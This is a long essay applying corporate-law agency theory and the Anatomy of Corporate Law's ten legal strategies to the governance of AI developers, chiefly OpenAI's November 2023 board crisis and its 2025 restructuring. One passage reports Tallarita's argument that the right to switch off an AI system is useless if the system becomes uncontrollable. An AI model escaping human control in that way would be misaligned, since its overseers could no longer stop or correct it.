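# The three agency problems of corporate law and the governance of AI companies

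## The three agency problems and the legal strategies against them

Corporate law sets out how companies are created, who may act for them, who shares in their profits and who is liable for their debts. A company is a legal person, which means it can own assets, sign contracts and borrow in its own name. Investors give it money in return for shares. Most shares carry votes, which shareholders use to elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and supervises the executives. This arrangement lets thousands of strangers pool their savings in one business without running it, but it makes them depend on the people who do run it.

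*The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (first published in 2004, with further editions in 2009 and 2017) compares how legal systems deal with this dependence. The second chapter of the 2009 edition, *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement* (Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman 2009), describes three conflicts: between managers and owners, between controlling and non-controlling owners, and between the firm and the outsiders it deals with. It then lists ten generic ways the law can protect the vulnerable side.

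The book's framework was designed for ordinary businesses, and two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are organized differently. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. At Anthropic, trustees who hold no shares elect most of the directors. Legal scholars have applied similar reasoning to both companies, but seldom the book's whole framework.

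### What an agency problem is

An agency problem arises whenever one party's welfare depends on the actions of another, who may act in their own interest instead. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. These terms are broader than in law, where an agent is someone with authority to act on another's behalf. In the economist's sense, a homeowner who pays for a new roof is a principal and the roofer is the agent. Armour and colleagues argue that the core difficulty is that the agent usually knows more than the principal. The homeowner cannot see what lies under the tiles, so the roofer can skimp, and the homeowner either gets a worse roof or pays a surveyor to check it. Both losses are agency costs, meaning value lost through the agent's self-interest or through the effort of monitoring it. These costs tend to grow with the complexity of the task and the agent's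 discretion, both of which are considerable in running a large company.

In the agency problem between managers and owners, the managers are the agents and the owners are the principals. Suppose the chief executive of a supermarket chain overpays for a rival because running a bigger company brings more pay and status. The chief executive then benefits at the shareholders' expense.

In the conflict between controlling and minority owners, the minority owners are the principals. A founder who owns 60% of a furniture maker might have it rent a warehouse from the founder's own property company at twice the market rate. For each extra dollar of rent, the founder loses sixty cents as a shareholder but gains a dollar as landlord. According to the chapter, this conflict arises wherever some owners control a decision that affects all of them, so even a minority with a veto can cause it.

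When a firm deals with outsiders, the firm (and behind it, its owners) is the agent, and the parties who contract with it, such as lenders, employees and customers, are the principals. For example, a company might get a bank loan because its business is steady, then put the money into a much riskier venture. If the venture succeeds, the shareholders keep the gain. If it fails, the bank bears much of the loss, because under limited liability shareholders do not answer for the company's debts with their own property.

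All three conflicts are harder to control when there are many principals. Ten thousand small shareholders cannot easily meet, and none gains enough from better management to justify spending a week reading the accounts, so they leave more to the managers' discretion. Shareholders may also disagree. If one wants dividends now and another wants growth, nobody can be sure what a loyal manager would do. Minority owners have the same problems with a controlling shareholder. The problems are worse for outsiders, because a bank wants caution, employees want secure jobs and customers want low prices, and a firm can nearly always point to one group that its decision served.

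Rules that protect principals from their agents often benefit the agents too. A lender who trusts the law to restrain a borrower will charge less interest, and investors who do not fear a controlling owner will pay more for shares. The chapter's test of a good solution is therefore the combined welfare of principals and agents. This matters later because some critics read the agency view as an argument for serving shareholders alone.

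### The ten strategies

A legal strategy is a generic method of protecting principals. Legislators may impose one, but a firm can often adopt it by contract or in its founding documents. Armour and colleagues divide the ten strategies into four regulatory strategies, which dictate terms of the relationship between principal and agent, and six governance strategies, which rely on the principals' powers over their agents or on the agents' incentives.

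| Type | What it works on | Before the agent acts | After the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | The agent's conduct | Rules | Standards |
| Regulatory | Joining and leaving | Entry | Exit |
| Governance | Appointments | Selection | Removal |
| Governance | Decisions | Initiation | Veto |
| Governance | The agent's incentives | Trusteeship | Reward |

Rules and standards both constrain the agent's conduct. A rule specifies in advance what the agent must or must not do. For example, a statute may limit the dividends a company can pay so that something remains for its creditors. A standard states a general norm and leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether the agent met it. Directors' fiduciary duties of loyalty and care are standards, as is the requirement that a deal between a company and its own insiders be "entirely fair". Few legal systems rely on rules alone to control such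 self-dealing, because the transactions vary too much and a list of prohibitions would show insiders which deals it left open.

Entry and exit strategies govern how principals join and leave. A company must disclose information about itself before it sells shares to the public, and some securities may be sold only to wealthy or expert buyers. Some places give shareholders who object to a merger a right to withdraw, which lets them demand the value their shares had before it. More commonly, shareholders can only sell to someone else, and a buyer who knows the company is mismanaged will pay less. Selling therefore protects shareholders poorly, but it lets an outsider buy enough shares to replace the managers, and the prospect of such a takeover disciplines them.

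Selection and removal, the powers to choose and dismiss directors, are central to corporate governance. Some countries also reserve board seats for minority owners or employees. Initiation and veto give principals a say in the decisions themselves, but they play a smaller part because a board exists so that owners need not make those decisions. Shareholders typically vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter, its founding document, but the chapter identifies no country that requires shareholders to initiate managerial decisions.

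The last two strategies, reward and trusteeship, change what the agent stands to gain. Reward ties the agent's returns to the principal's. Stock options do this for executives, and a rule that every share receives the same dividend does it, up to a point, for controlling owners. Trusteeship gives a decision to someone who has no financial stake in it and relies on their conscience, pride and reputation. For example, an independent director may approve or reject a deal between the company and its chief executive. An auditor plays a similar role, provided that consulting fees from the same client have not compromised the auditor's independence. Economists call such motives "low-powered" because they are less sharply focused than money, but Armour and colleagues argue that for most people in most circumstances moral motives count for more.

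They present the list as an aid to thought and warn against treating it as a strict classification. One device can serve several strategies at once. For example, a single vote in a director election can both select new directors and remove old ones.

### Who makes the strategies work

A rule or standard is of little use unless someone outside the relationship can establish what the agent did. Regulatory strategies therefore need courts or agencies with expertise and integrity, and disclosure good enough to give them evidence. Governance strategies depend less on the state. A shareholder who has lost confidence in the chief executive can vote for different directors without having to prove anything. But these strategies require principals who can act together easily, and courts are still needed to settle who holds which power.

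The chapter therefore concludes that where a few families or institutions hold most of a company's shares, as in much of the world, owners can control managers through votes. Regulators and judges do more of this work where shareholders are scattered, as in many American companies. But large owners who are strong enough to discipline managers may also be strong enough to exploit the other owners.

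Enforcement can start with public bodies, private parties or gatekeepers. Public enforcers include prosecutors, securities regulators, and stock exchanges whose rules are backed by a credible threat of state action. They can punish misconduct afterwards or withhold approval beforehand. Private parties mostly act afterwards, by suing or refusing to deal; a falling share price is also a private sanction. Gatekeepers are professionals, such as accountants and lawyers, whose cooperation a transaction needs and who face penalties if they let misconduct through. An auditor can stop a fraud without a trial by refusing to sign off the accounts, but auditors then become agents too and need monitoring themselves.

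The 2017 edition, by Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, keeps this framework with small changes. Its contents pages now list trusteeship and reward before the appointment powers and include a new section on penalties. *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (2017), a University of Oxford blog post by four of the book's eleven authors, describes the larger revisions. The new edition adds Brazil to the countries covered, discusses the regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis and the growing role of institutional investors, and adds material on "external constituencies", people who have no contract with the company.

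### Control without a matching stake

The warehouse example depended on the difference between what a controller gains privately and what they lose as a shareholder. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) works out how fast the damage grows as the controller's own stake shrinks. It studies firms in which someone has secure control but only a small part of the cash-flow rights, which entitle an owner to a share of the firm's profits and value and are distinct from votes.

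Such a structure is easy to build. A company can issue two classes of shares and attach the votes to one of them. A pyramid of companies has the same effect. A person who owns half of a company that owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, controls the third with 12.5% of its cash-flow rights. In figures from 1990, the Swedish holding company Investor had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux and less than 7% of the equity. A controller with a small stake escapes both of the usual constraints, being safe from removal and bearing little of the cost of any waste. Managers of a company with scattered shareholders may also own little of it, but a takeover can remove them. A majority owner is safe from removal but bears most of the cost of any waste.

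In the model, a firm must choose between project X and project Y. Each has a total value V, which consists of cash for all shareholders and a private benefit B for the controller alone, perhaps from self-dealing. Project Y is worth more in total, while project X offers the larger private benefit. A controller with a fraction a of the cash-flow rights receives that fraction of the cash plus the whole private benefit, and so picks X when

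a × (V of X − B of X) + B of X > a × (V of Y − B of Y) + B of Y.

Collecting the terms gives the condition in its useful form:

V of Y − V of X < ((1 − a) / a) × (B of X − B of Y).

The controller, who holds a stake of a, prefers the worse project whenever the loss in total value is smaller than the extra private benefit multiplied by (1 − a)/a. Suppose project Y yields 100 in cash, while project X yields 91 in cash and 1 in private benefit, a loss of 8 in total value. With a stake of 10%, the multiplier is 9, so the controller will accept any loss below 9. The controller gets 10 from Y and 10.1 from X (9.1 in cash plus the private benefit of 1). Choosing X therefore gains the controller 0.1 and costs the other shareholders 8.1. With a stake of 50%, the multiplier falls to 1, and the controller picks Y, which pays 50 against 46.5 from X.

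The multiplier rises ever more steeply as the stake falls, from 1 at a half to 9 at a tenth and 99 at a hundredth. In the paper's illustration, the extra private benefit equals 3% of the value of project X. A controller with half the cash-flow rights turns down the better project only if its advantage is under 3%, but one with a tenth turns it down if the advantage is under 27%. The same arithmetic applies to decisions about the size of the firm. If an asset gives the controller private benefits equal to 5% of its value, a controller with a 10% stake will refuse to sell it for less than 45% above that value. Bebchuk and colleagues describe these as potential costs, since law and reputation may restrain a controller where ownership does not.

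The formula was developed for shareholders, but it also applies to a controller who owns no shares. The model predicts that such a controller will choose whichever option brings more private benefit, however small the difference and however large the loss to the firm. If no option brings any private benefit, the model predicts no preference, and the choice depends on motives that it leaves out. Trusteeship is a bet on this second case, which requires that the trustee own no shares and have nothing else to gain.

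### Strangers and purposes

The general definition of an agency problem is broad enough to cover anyone whose welfare depends on a firm. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017), the opening chapter of the third edition, describes the conflict between the firm and outsiders more narrowly, as a conflict with "other contractual counterparties". A driver whose brakes fail fits this description as a customer of the carmaker, but a pedestrian hit by the car has no contract with the carmaker and fits only by extension.

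A bank that distrusts a company can raise the interest rate, ask for security or refuse to lend. A pedestrian injured by the company had no such options, which is why the 2017 chapter doubts that limited liability toward injured third parties is necessary or even socially valuable. The strategies of entry, exit, selection and removal only work for people who have some relationship with the company. Others must rely mostly on regulation from outside corporate law, though the book's new material on external constituencies describes lawmakers' attempts to add protection through corporate law itself.

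Pargendler, who co-wrote the third edition, has since gone further. *Deprogramming Corporations* (2026) argues that the focus on agency costs has narrowed people's view of corporate law, because it leaves each social harm to some other field: pollution to environmental law, workers' interests to labor law. This division fails when the other field is weak, and companies can use political influence to weaken it. Regulators also cannot foresee every choice a company will face, so whoever controls the company decides the rest. Pargendler would keep economic analysis, which much of the essay relies on, but criticizes its users for the questions they have left out.

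Nonprofits also fit the scheme poorly. Hansmann, writing in 1980, identified a nonprofit's defining feature as a ban on distributing profits to the people who control it. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it must put what is left toward its purpose. Its managers are agents who can still be lazy or self-serving, but their principal is a purpose, such as curing a disease. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Exit, Voice, and Liability* analyzes devices that commercial and non-commercial organizations have used against self-interested managers since the Renaissance, including the right to withdraw and the right to take part in management. A purpose cannot exercise either right, so a person must do so on its behalf, and that person is another agent.

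The public benefit corporation lies between the two forms. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company.

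Under the statute, the duty to balance is a lenient standard. A director satisfies it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $10 billion, the threshold is $200 million before a stock market listing and $2 million after it. A listing therefore lets many more shareholders sue, but they all have a financial interest of the kind that the directors must weigh against the public purpose. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

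### The costs of control by owners

Several of the ten strategies give principals more power, on the assumption that they will use it well enough to justify giving it to them. *Principal Costs* (Goshen and Squire 2017) argues that investors also create costs when they exercise control. Competence costs come from honest mistakes, as when shareholders press a drug company to drop research whose promise they cannot judge. Conflict costs come from self-interest, as when a fund that needs cash this year forces the sale of a business that would be worth more in five. Managers create both kinds too. Giving either side more power raises the costs that side creates and lowers those the other creates. The size of each change depends on the firm's strategy, its industry and the people involved, so the best division of control differs from firm to firm.

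Goshen and Squire cite the *Anatomy* as an example of scholarship that attends to just one of the four categories, the disloyalty of agents. They point out that people who own all of a company often hire managers although they don't need to raise money from others, so they must be hiring them for their competence. Companies also go public with two classes of shares, or with boards that shareholders can replace only in stages. If such arrangements were simply harmful, these firms should do consistently worse, but Goshen and Squire find no consistent relationship between the arrangements and firm performance in the empirical studies. They conclude that lawmakers should presume that a firm's chosen structure is efficient, "in the absence of clear market failures".

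The objection is right about competence, because the chapter defines the problem as one of motivating agents, and that definition excludes an owner's honest mistakes. The conflict costs are less new. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, applies the new vocabulary to activist shareholders who own little of a firm but gain enough influence to demand changes that benefit themselves. A defender of the agency view can reply that this is the old conflict among owners, in which those with influence are the agents of those without it.

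The presumption of efficiency is more open to attack. The lack of an average effect across companies does not show that each company chose well, since good and bad choices could cancel out. Pargendler recounts that in 2005 Bebchuk called a similar faith in existing arrangements "Panglossian", after Voltaire's philosopher who believed that he lived in the best of all possible worlds. The presumption is hardest to defend for controllers with very small stakes, whom Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018) single out in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* as raising especially severe concerns. One reason is that a founder who held half the equity when investors accepted the structure may later sell down to a tenth and keep the votes. Under the formula, the multiplier then rises from 1 to 9 without anyone having chosen that increase.

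Protecting people who never dealt with the firm is a different kind of problem. Goshen and Squire expect a firm to minimize the total costs that reduce its own value. Harm to these outsiders counts toward that total only to the extent that the firm has to pay for it, so investors and managers could strike the best possible bargain with each other and still leave outsiders unprotected.

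## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the crisis of November 2023

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It had no owners and was funded by donations. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their fiduciary duties to the charity's purposes. Typically only another director or the state attorney general can sue over a breach of such duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Delaware, whose law governs the nonprofit, does not let donors sue.

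### A company inside a charity

By 2019 the directors had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and staff they wanted. They moved the employees into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company in the announcement *OpenAI LP*. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

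The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Two rules were meant to keep the directors independent. Only a minority could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

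Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion. By 2023 it owned 49% of the subsidiary, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The profit cap was not much of a restraint at the time either. At a cap of 100 times the investment, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on $13 billion, so OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap limited Microsoft's returns.

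Scholars who have written about OpenAI do not sort its arrangements by the *Anatomy*'s ten strategies, but most of them fit.

| Party | Strategies on its side | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit board, acting for the mission | Selection and removal of the chief executive; initiation and veto over the subsidiary's decisions | Reward, since no one could tie pay to humanity's benefit |
| Microsoft and other investors | Entry (a written warning before they invested); reward (staff held equity too, so they gained when investors did) | Selection, removal and veto |
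| Employees | Exit, by resigning | A vote |
| The public | Trusteeship (directors with no financial stake); a standard (the directors' duty to the mission) | A vote, a way to leave and a right to sue |

OpenAI warned investors that they could lose all of their money and advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation."

### Five days in November

On the morning of November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three were executives of the company: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the outsiders together made up a majority.

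At noon, in a video call without Brockman, the other directors told Altman that he was removed as chief executive and as a director. In its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), OpenAI said the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but it gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. He resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

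Fried and Reiter reconstruct the following days from press reports. Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer would be astonishing in an ordinary company, but it was at least arguable in law at OpenAI, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and the investors had agreed in writing that their interests came second to it.

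On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that removing Altman was the "only path" to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team, and assured OpenAI's other employees of jobs. On November 20, 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

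The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors were pulling out of such purchases during the crisis and considering valuing the equity at zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were now worth about $2.8 million.

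The board agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman. Every director except D'Angelo stepped down, and two new directors joined. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The board and its chief executive

In OpenAI's case, the mission took the owners' place as principal in the conflict between managers and owners, and the board exercised the owners' powers on its behalf. The board's main power was to remove the chief executive, which required no proof of wrongdoing. The outside directors depended on the executives for much of what they knew about the company. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. A board in that position cannot easily tell whether a chief executive is serving the mission, so it may reasonably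 treat a lack of candor alone as grounds for dismissal.

This reading fits most of what has come out since, though the evidence is thin and much of it comes from interested parties. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the events. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because their relationship had broken down and they had lost trust in each other. The summary adds that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances were not the cause, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also reports. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticized the directors for moving quickly, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

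More evidence came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins went to trial. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They were defending a decision that had cost most of them their seats, and the board that commissioned the review had an interest in moving on with Altman in charge. Despite these interests, trust is central to both accounts.

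Whether safety also mattered is still disputed. Press accounts from the time say that directors worried Altman was commercializing products too hastily, and that he quarreled with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Toner later said that the aim of firing Altman was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Safety and loss of trust are related explanations, because a board whose job is to keep AI safe needs accurate information from the chief executive. It could lose trust in him for reasons connected with safety without objecting to any particular product.

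Financial self-interest explains less of the crisis. Fried and Reiter count Altman among the directors who could not then hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, so he is a poor fit for the standard example of a manager who overpays for a rival to earn a bigger salary. The outside directors had no equity either. Their worst error seems to have been one of judgment. The review that Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* found that they did not realize the dismissal would destabilize the company. In Goshen and Squire's terms this was a competence cost, and neither the right to remove Altman nor the directors' lack of a stake protected against it.

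The directors' right to act without proof also turned out to be less useful in practice than it appears. Although they did not have to justify themselves to a court, they needed to keep the staff, who wanted reasons.

### Investors without votes

In the conflict between those who control a firm and its other owners, OpenAI's board was an extreme case of a controller with a small stake, since its outside directors had no stake at all. Bebchuk and colleagues' formula is of little help here because the directors apparently did not stand to gain financially from removing Altman. They were willing to risk all of the investors' money for another purpose, a possibility disclosed in the investors' paperwork.

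Investors had no formal power to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could change employers, and it ran on Microsoft's computers. Earlier that year, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft therefore did not need to outvote the board, because it could hire OpenAI's employees.

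*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita 2023) pointed out this weakness within weeks of the crisis. As Matteo Gatti summarizes the point in a review for the online law journal Jotwell, by hiring Altman and the team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Microsoft's plan therefore threatened the other investors too. Microsoft would have lost much of the value of its 49% but gained the researchers, while Thrive and the rest would have held stakes in a company with almost no staff. Unusually, Microsoft had acquired a controller's power over its fellow investors even though it had no vote, which created the kind of conflict among owners that Armour and colleagues describe.

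### Staff and the public

The book classes employees as outsiders, but OpenAI's staff hardly needed the law's protection. Their skills were scarce, another employer had promised to hire them, and they could act together despite their numbers. Within three days, about 91% had signed the same letter.

People who might suffer from unsafe AI had no such options. They could not resign, and most had no contract with OpenAI that they could refuse to renew. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could in principle enforce the nonprofit's purposes, but enforcement is slow and the dispute lasted five days. The public's main protection was the board. Once the staff and Microsoft had forced most of the directors out, that protection depended on the good faith of their replacements.

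### Do guardians do too little or too much?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the crisis as a case of guardians who were too weak. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose model concerns public companies with many small shareholders. If a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits by polluting, shareholders sell even if they dislike pollution, because none has enough votes to feel responsible for the outcome. Managers who foresee such a takeover pollute first to keep their jobs.

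OpenAI was private and its investors could not vote, so this mechanism could not operate. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter proposes another mechanism. Young companies have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay for scarce labor and computing power with equity. An employee on salary alone tends to prefer a stable company, whereas an employee with equity also benefits from risky growth. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI had taken power away from its shareholders, but it gave the same financial incentives to the people it most needed to keep.

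The chapter discusses two remedies. A company could tie the number of shares employees receive to safety, but someone would have to measure safety, and shares that vest after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work may cause harm in twenty years. Or it could pay staff in cash raised from special bonds, including some that, if the founders abandon the mission, convert into equity and dilute everyone else's stake. Few investors are likely to want such bonds.

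This account of November 2023 is plausible, and the chapter admits that it is speculative. The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to sign. But they may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a decision that nobody had explained to them, and we can't tell their motives from their signatures. Sutskever and Murati signed, although later reports counted both among the more safety-minded people at the company. The threat was also an odd way for employees to protect their equity, because carrying it out would have made their shares nearly worthless unless Microsoft compensated them. It made financial sense mainly if they were bluffing or assumed the shares were already lost.

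Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, think this kind of criticism misses half the danger. They call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and may override investors for the sake of a mission. Nobody can vote such guardians out, and nobody can design incentives that reliably lead toward a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter describe them as "agents without principals". These directors may give in to profit, but they may also take the mission too far, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended.

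Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of eleven seats belonged to independent directors who elected one another. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, while the board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Any conflicts stayed out of public view for two decades. In July 2021, the board moved to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory over Unilever's objections, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving it the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company changed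 the bylaws, which led to the departure of all the independent directors.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either episode would have happened if the directors had been accountable to people with money at risk.

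The Ben & Jerry's case supports Fried and Reiter better than OpenAI does, though its financial damage is also hard to measure. Unilever's shares fell by up to 6% in the month of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that month. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, without saying which. At OpenAI, the investors came close to disaster but were much richer three months later. Sutskever and Murati left later still, and may have done so for other reasons. To say that the board made OpenAI less safe, one would also have to know how safe it would have been if the directors had never acted, or if they had held out. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' motives are uncertain and argue that the outcome was bad whatever they were. That argument works for the harm to investors,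 but the claim that the directors defeated their own purpose requires some idea of what that purpose was.

The sample is also tiny, as they acknowledge. They exclude mission-controlled companies without outside investors, such as Patagonia, and those whose mission depends on profits, such as Hershey, whose controlling trust uses the dividends to fund a school. That leaves two companies whose investors had no way to remove the guardians, and both had a crisis. Even if each such arrangement had a 50% chance of ending badly, both would do so a quarter of the time. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also worked tolerably for twenty years, longer than many companies survive.

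The two readings disagree mainly about the remedy. Within one week OpenAI's directors took a drastic step and then proved too weak to sustain it, which supports each reading in part. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's remedy is to reduce the profit stakes of the people around the board. Fried and Reiter see more merit in letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's failsafe does, though they accept that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. At OpenAI the staff and Microsoft forced the guardians out without any such clause. A formal power might have made the directors more cautious beforehand, but it would have given more influence to investors, from whom the structure was supposed to protect the mission.

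### The case for public regulation

Tallarita doubts that any version of this will be enough. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) sets out the lessons Tallarita drew from the crisis. A company serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives. Making directors independent is not enough, because a director with no reason to favor profit may have no strong reason to pursue the social goal either. Boards also need "cognitive distance", meaning members who see the risks differently from the developers. Since the profit motive is so hard to suppress, Tallarita thinks the best hope for a private solution is to make safety profitable. A company that bound itself completely to its mission would struggle to compete with less scrupulous rivals for funding.

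No contract can foresee everything, so corporate law gives someone the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. This right lets an owner shut down a factory that turns out to be dangerous, but the right to switch off an AI system is useless if the system becomes uncontrollable. Tallarita therefore calls for "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards, with corporate governance helping during the transition.

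The crisis did not test that argument, because no AI system was out of control. It does support a more modest case for regulation. The board had authority only over OpenAI, whose employees could have carried on the same work at Microsoft under directors with no such mission. A public rule binding on every developer would still have applied to them. Fried and Reiter similarly say that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if competitors take up the projects they abandon. But they also note that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this fast. A regulator that relies on companies to report what they have built would also face much the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors did with Altman.

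## OpenAI's restructuring and its public enforcers, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to turn its commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation no longer overseen by the nonprofit that had dismissed him. Under these earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mostly have given out charitable grants, according to the tax scholar Ellen Aprill in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

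Some of the plan's opponents had worked at OpenAI, including Page Hedley, who helped organize open letters under the name Not for Private Gain. The letters urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Price was only part of the problem. A charity that sells control of a business can fund a lot of good work with the proceeds, but OpenAI's charity existed to make sure that one particular technology turned out well, and grants to hospitals, however large, would not have restored its power to stop an unsafe release.

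Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of the restructuring in October 2024, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta also investigated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. Jennings then spent months reviewing the revised plan and used a financial adviser to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal. On October 28, 2025, she announced that she did not object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

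### The terms

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The restructuring also removed the old profit caps. The nonprofit had a claim on profits above those caps, which would have yielded money only after enormous success, and it exchanged that claim for an ordinary stake that is valuable now.

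Microsoft held roughly 27% after the restructuring, down from 49% in 2023, and kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation, but has no power to appoint directors. The Foundation has that power through a special class of shares, regardless of its economic stake.

The conditions appear in Delaware's announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed.

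| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To appoint and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | It lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its board may give up |
| To veto a sale of the company, a change of its mission and most new shares that carry votes for directors | The Foundation | Most of its directors have also sat on the company's board |
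| To approve company actions on safety and security, and to halt a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | It depends on the company for information |
| To receive warning before a change of control or mission | The attorneys general | They have no veto and would have to go to court |

Both documents describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. Even if investors share the power to remove directors, they cannot choose replacements. Fried and Reiter therefore think the restructuring did little to reduce the danger they see in mission guardians.

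Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Another condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Hedley, who had wanted the states to block the deal, called this rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings".

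The rule is stricter than balancing, but somebody has to decide which questions are about safety. Releasing a model that can break into computer networks clearly raises a safety question. Launching an ordinary product a month early, with less time for testing, could count as a safety question or a commercial one, and the company's directors will usually be the first to classify it. If they classify it wrongly, the Foundation is the obvious party to object, but most of its directors would be objecting to a decision they had made as directors of the company.

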